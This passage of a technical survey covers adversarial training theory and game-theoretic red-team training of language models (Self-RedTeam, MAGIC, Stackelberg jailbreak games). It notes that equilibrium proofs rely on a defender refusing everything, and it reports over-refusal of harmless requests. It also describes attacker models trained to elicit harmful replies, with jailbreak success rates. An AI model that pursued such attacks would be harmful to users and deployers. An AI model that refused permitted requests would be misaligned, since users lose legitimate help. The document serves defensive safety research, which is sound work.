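Wang and colleagues, who introduced FOSC in 2019, also worked out how an imperfect attack affects the learner. They suppose that every attack used in training has a FOSC of at most δ, and they make three assumptions:

- The loss is smooth in the model's parameters and in the inputs. In particular, the gradient in w changes by at most M times the change in the input.
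- The loss is μ-strongly concave in the perturbation, over the whole permitted set.
- The learner's gradient estimates have variance at most σ².

With a suitable step size, the average over T training steps of the expected value of ‖∇Φ(w)‖² is then at most

4σ√(LΔ/T) + 2M²δ/μ,

where L is the smoothness constant of the worst-case loss Φ and Δ is the gap between its starting value and its minimum.

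The first term shrinks as training continues, and bringing the gradient's norm down to ε takes about 1/ε⁴ updates of the model, not counting the steps used to find attacks. More training does not reduce the second term. It arises because, under strong concavity, an attack with a FOSC of δ is within √(δ/μ) of the worst one, so the learner's gradient is off by at most M√(δ/μ). If M and μ are both 1, attacks with a FOSC of 0.005 leave a squared error of 0.01, or a gradient norm of 0.1. Reaching a norm of 0.01 would require a FOSC below 0.00005.

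The second assumption fails for ReLU networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. As long as a perturbation doesn't switch any unit on or off, the network's output scores are linear in the input. Cross-entropy is convex in those scores, so the loss is then convex in the perturbation and cannot be strongly concave. Wang and colleagues cite work on distributional robustness to justify the assumption. A large enough penalty on the perturbation can make a smooth loss strongly concave, but their experiments use a fixed limit on the perturbation instead of a penalty.

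### Using FOSC to schedule the attack

In the experiments, Wang and colleagues trained on weak attacks first and stronger ones later. The attack took up to ten projected steps to increase the loss, and stopped early on any image whose FOSC had fallen below a threshold. The threshold fell steadily from 0.5 at the start of training to zero at epoch 40 of 50 on MNIST and epoch 100 of 120 on CIFAR-10. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

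The table shows accuracy on clean test images and under two attacks that use the model's parameters. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. Both attacks reduced the accuracy of small undefended networks to zero.

| Data and network | Training | Clean | 20-step attack | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | Standard adversarial | 97.61% | 90.62% | 91.03% |
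| MNIST, 4 layers | FOSC schedule | 97.96% | 91.27% | 91.47% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | Standard adversarial | 66.31% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | FOSC schedule | 72.17% | 42.40% | 37.26% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Standard adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | FOSC schedule | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they predate AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that has become the standard test. Even in 2019, the benefit depended on the attack. For the WideResNet, it was 2.9 percentage points under the 20-step attack but only 0.5 under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

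The theorem doesn't explain why the schedule helped. It requires a single δ that covers the whole run, and with the initial threshold of 0.5, the permanent error is M²/μ, or 1 if both constants are 1. To make the bound small, the learner would have to use strong attacks from the start, but Wang and colleagues found that using a weak one-step attack for the first 20 epochs of CIFAR-10 training improved the final robustness.

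FOSC has proved more useful as a warning sign. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied a popular variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and perturbed images. They trained models on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, using the same settings with different random seeds. One run had 24.4% accuracy under a ten-step gradient attack and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another had 28.7% under the gradient attack but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. In unstable runs like the second, FOSC rose sharply during training. The loss had become so rugged that gradient attacks stalled before finding perturbations that fooled the model, though an attack using only queries found many of them.

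### When several perturbations are equally bad

A learner usually finds one strong perturbation for each input and takes a gradient step as if that perturbation were fixed. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used Danskin's theorem to argue that this step lowers the worst-case loss whenever the perturbation maximizes the loss and the gradient isn't zero. The paper shows that the worst-case loss rises when w moves along the gradient, and concludes that it must fall in the opposite direction. That doesn't follow at a kink, since a function like |w| rises in both directions from 0.

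Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample in which the step raises the worst-case loss at any learning rate. A simple case shows how this happens. Suppose the model has two parameters and there are two possible attacks, with losses

1 + w₁ + 2w₂ and 1 + w₁ − 2w₂.

At w = (0, 0) both losses are 1, so both attacks are worst cases. If the learner trains on the first attack with a step size of 0.1, w moves to (−0.1, −0.2). The first loss falls to 0.5, but the second rises to 1.3. With a smaller step, the worst-case loss rises less, but it still rises.

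Their remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), uses several perturbations for each update. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that DDi searches for the best weighted combination of their gradients. In the example, the best weights are equal, so the combined gradient is (1, 0). A step of 0.1 against it lowers both losses to 0.9.

On CIFAR-10, DDi improved robustness faster than standard adversarial training early on, and its training was more stable. But standard adversarial training did better for networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a common way to rescale the signals inside a network. Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain this.

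The counterexample refutes the claim that every step makes progress, but it is consistent with the convergence rates for concave followers. The proofs of those rates allow for kinks by tracking the Moreau envelope, so the worst-case loss may rise on some steps. In the example, if the learner next trains on the second attack, w moves to (−0.2, 0) and both losses are 0.8, so the two steps together lower the worst-case loss by 0.2.

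Cycling is a more serious problem. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that when players take turns choosing exact best responses, play may never converge, even for a linear classifier in a simple statistical model. The game has exactly one pure Nash equilibrium, whose classifier is robust, but this way of training can fail to find it.

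### Attacking the loss instead of the error rate

The learner and attacker ultimately care about how often the model makes a mistake. This error rate jumps as w changes, so gradient methods need a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. Cross-entropy is the usual choice, and in standard adversarial training the learner minimises it while the attacker maximises it.

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that cross-entropy suits the learner but not the attacker. With suitable scaling, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so the learner limits the number of mistakes by lowering it. The attacker, however, can raise it without causing any mistakes.

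The paper's example has ten classes. One perturbation makes the model give the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. Another makes it give the correct class 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51. Only the second causes a mistake, but the cross-entropy is 2.21 for the first and 0.71 for the second, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first.

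Robey and colleagues propose a remedy that gives the players different objectives. The attacker maximises the margin by which a wrong class outscores the correct one. It searches for the best perturbation for each wrong class and keeps the one with the largest margin. A positive margin means that the perturbation causes a mistake. If the searches find the true maxima and none is positive, no permitted perturbation causes a mistake. The learner then minimises cross-entropy on the perturbed inputs. The attack is called BETA, for best targeted attack.

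On CIFAR-10, BETA matched AutoAttack's measurements of how robust leading models were. Training against BETA gave about the same robustness as standard adversarial training and avoided robust overfitting, in which a model becomes less robust on test data late in training. However, BETA requires nine searches per image on CIFAR-10 and would require 999 with 1,000 classes. Each search is a non-concave problem, so in practice a failed attack doesn't prove that an input is safe.

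Training on the surrogate still gives some guarantee of robustness, although Robey and colleagues say that it voids all such guarantees. If a permitted perturbation causes a mistake, the maximum surrogate loss is at least as large as the loss at that perturbation. The average maximum loss therefore bounds the error rate under attack, as long as the attacker finds the maximum. But the bound can be very loose, and training may concentrate on perturbations that do no harm. With only two classes the problem disappears, because cross-entropy then rises exactly when the margin does, so both objectives have the same best attack.

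When the attacker and learner have different objectives, the game is general-sum, and the learner cannot use Danskin's theorem to treat the attack as fixed when computing its gradient. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists a convergence analysis of BETA as future work.

### Proofs for simpler models

In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora (2023) prove a full convergence result for adversarial training of two-layer networks, including how many iterations it needs. The result holds for any width and any starting point, if a linear classifier can separate the classes.

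The attacker also gets its own objective, which is a lower bound on the error. If z is the model's margin in favour of the correct answer, the learner's loss might be log(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Reflecting this function about the origin gives the attacker −log(1 + eᶻ) to maximise. Both functions rise as z falls, so they have the same best attack, but the reflected one is easier to maximise by gradient steps. At z = 10, where the model is confidently right, the learner's loss has a slope of about 0.00005 in size, while the reflected loss has a slope of almost 1. This change makes it possible to prove that projected gradient steps find a good attack.

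Two papers from 2026 continue to get more precise results by narrowing the setting. *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* derives the exact path of stochastic gradient descent as the number of dimensions grows, for perturbations limited in Euclidean length. It also proves that training converges to a unique fixed point under a stability condition. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* shows that when the learner takes large steps, the squared distance between the weights and a reference sequence grows at most logarithmically with the number of steps.

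### Four games for language models

In a language model game, the attacker writes a prompt meant to get a harmful answer and the defender writes the reply. A reward model, usually another language model, then scores the exchange.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present Self-RedTeam, which trains a single model to play both attacker and defender. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) train separate attacker and defender models, updating one while freezing the other. In both games the attacker moves first, and the defender sees the attacker's prompt before replying.

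In *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, Han and Zhu (2025) model a whole conversation. They make the defender the leader because each of its replies shapes what the attacker tries next.

The fourth game is about errors in preference models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer and are used to train language models. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) describes the leader as the defender and the follower as the attacker. The leader writes an answer to an ordinary prompt. The follower sees it and writes a second answer, chosen to make several preference models disagree about which is better. The leader tries to keep that disagreement small.

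| Game | Moves first | Equilibrium | Proved at equilibrium | Rate of convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam (Liu and colleagues) | Attacker | Nash | The defender's reply to every prompt is safe | None |
| MAGIC (Wen and colleagues) | Attacker | Subgame perfect | Every reply the defender might give is safe | None |
| Jailbreak conversations (Han and Zhu) | Defender | Subgame-perfect Stackelberg, with a local approximation | No separate safety theorem | None |
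| Preference-model errors (Formenti and colleagues) | Defender | Stackelberg | With regularisation, it is unique and has an explicit formula | Exponential, but only for tables |

### What safety at equilibrium means

The proof for Self-RedTeam shows that the defender replies safely to every prompt at a Nash equilibrium. The defender scores −1 for an unsafe reply and at least 0 for a safe one. If it gave an unsafe reply to some prompt at equilibrium, the attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender's average score would have to be −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing every request, so the original strategies were not an equilibrium.

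This argument assumes the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt, but language models usually choose their replies partly at random. For random replies, it shows only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0. Suppose the attacker always sends prompt P, where the defender can do no better than refuse and score 0. On prompt Q, the defender gives an unsafe answer half the time and an excellent answer, which scores 1, the other half, so that its average score is at least 0. The attacker gains nothing by switching to Q, and the defender gains nothing by improving its replies to a prompt the attacker never sends. These strategies are therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though half the replies to Q are unsafe.

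MAGIC rules this out by using a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must best-respond to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Every reply the defender might give then has the highest score available for that prompt. That score is at least 0, because a refusal or other safe fallback always scores at least 0. This argument doesn't depend on the attacker, so it would hold even if no one had trained one.

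It does require the defender to choose its reply to each prompt separately. A real model uses the same weights for all prompts, and a change that improves one reply can make another worse. The model may therefore be unable to represent the best response to every prompt at once. The argument for Self-RedTeam makes a weaker assumption about what the model can represent, requiring only that the defender can refuse everything.

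A defender that always refuses is not very useful, and the training reward for Self-RedTeam penalises refusing harmless requests. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues treat this penalty as a constraint on the defender. The constraint excludes the defender that always refuses, which the proof relies on, so the theorem does not apply verbatim, contrary to what they say. The proof would work if some permitted defender answered harmless requests and was safe on every prompt, but someone would have to show that such a defender exists.

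In both theorems, "safe" means safe according to the reward model. If the reward model fails to detect a kind of harm, the equilibrium does not protect against it.

The local equilibrium of Han and Zhu is weaker still. They consider the full equilibrium intractable to compute because the set of possible prompts is unlimited. Their local version requires only that the current prompt fails and that variations on it succeed at an average rate of at most ε. If one variation in 100 always succeeds and the rest always fail, this condition holds with ε = 0.01, although a best-responding attacker would use the successful variation every time.

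### Does training reach the equilibrium?

Liu and colleagues state that their theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee convergence to one. Wen and colleagues call computing their equilibrium exactly "generally intractable" and approximate it by alternating between the players. Balcan and colleagues showed that, for linear classifiers, alternating can fail even when every response is exact.

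When the players share one model, training can also stop at a point that isn't game-stationary. Self-RedTeam adds the training signals from the two roles, which can cancel out while each role could still improve.

Only Formenti and colleagues prove a rate. They add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and τ is the penalty's strength for the follower. If u is the disagreement an answer would cause, the follower's best response multiplies the reference model's probability of that answer by e^(u/τ) and rescales so that the probabilities add to 1. For example, suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model, with u = 0 for the first and u = 1 for the second. If τ = 0.5, the follower picks the second 88% of the time.

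The algorithm approaches this solution exponentially fast. Each step multiplies the bound on the follower's error by 1 − ητ, where η is the follower's step size. The bound on the leader's error shrinks in the same way but more slowly. If the leader's factor is 0.95, 90 steps reduce the bound by a factor of 100. The bounds apply to the final policies, not just to an average or a randomly chosen step.

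The problem is easy because the follower has a separate list of probabilities for each prompt and each answer by the leader, so its best response to an answer doesn't depend on how often the leader gives it. If ητ = 1, the follower reaches its exact best response in one step. A computer that could store all these lists wouldn't need the algorithm, because it could calculate both players' policies from the formulas.

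A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 pieces, too many for any computer to store. Formenti and colleagues therefore train neural networks with a related method, which the theorem doesn't cover. Their early runs were often unstable until the researchers gradually increased the follower's learning rate relative to the leader's.

### What happened in the experiments

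Wen and colleagues tested both jailbreak defences on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. The first four rows show how often attacks succeeded, so lower is better. The last row shows how often the model answered harmless requests.

| Test | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful prompts, WildGuardTest | 36.5% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| Disguised harmful prompts, WildJailbreak | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% |
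| Strongest automated single-prompt attack tested | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |
| Attacks over several turns | 94.9% | 89.9% | 85.4% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 94.0% | 90.4% | 94.5% |

MAGIC did better than Self-RedTeam in every row. The comparison may favour MAGIC on the two sets of disguised prompts, because the model that judged the replies to them was also MAGIC's reward model during training.

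These results also show that MAGIC's training did not reach the equilibrium in the theorem. At that equilibrium, the reward model would classify every reply to every prompt as safe, but it classified 19.8% of the replies on WildJailbreak as harmful. The contest between attackers and defenders became stable late in training, which Wen and colleagues took as a sign of equilibrium, but stability shows only that the players had stopped improving against each other.

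Training against an attacker that adapts seems to help, but not always by making the model safer. Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with training on a fixed set of attacks, using a 14-billion-parameter model and including ordinary conversations in both cases. Attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 37.2% of the time against Self-RedTeam and 50.5% against the model trained on fixed attacks, but the two were about equal on another set of jailbreaks. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic for 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% in self-play.

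In one test of MAGIC, the adaptive attacker made the defender more useful but not safer. When Wen and colleagues froze the attacker, the jailbreak success rate on WildJailbreak was 12.7%, compared with 19.8% for the full method. But the defender answered only 81.2% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 94.5% for the full method.

Formenti and colleagues tested whether their game finds errors in preference models, using a language model's judgments in place of human ones. They flagged a pair of answers if it caused as much disagreement as the top 10% of pairs from the untrained players. After training, 9.6% of all pairs were both flagged and confirmed as errors, up from 4.4%. The share of pairs with errors, flagged or not, fell from 34.3% to 19.4%, so the game made errors easier to find without making them more common. They have not yet tested whether correcting these errors makes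 the models more reliable.
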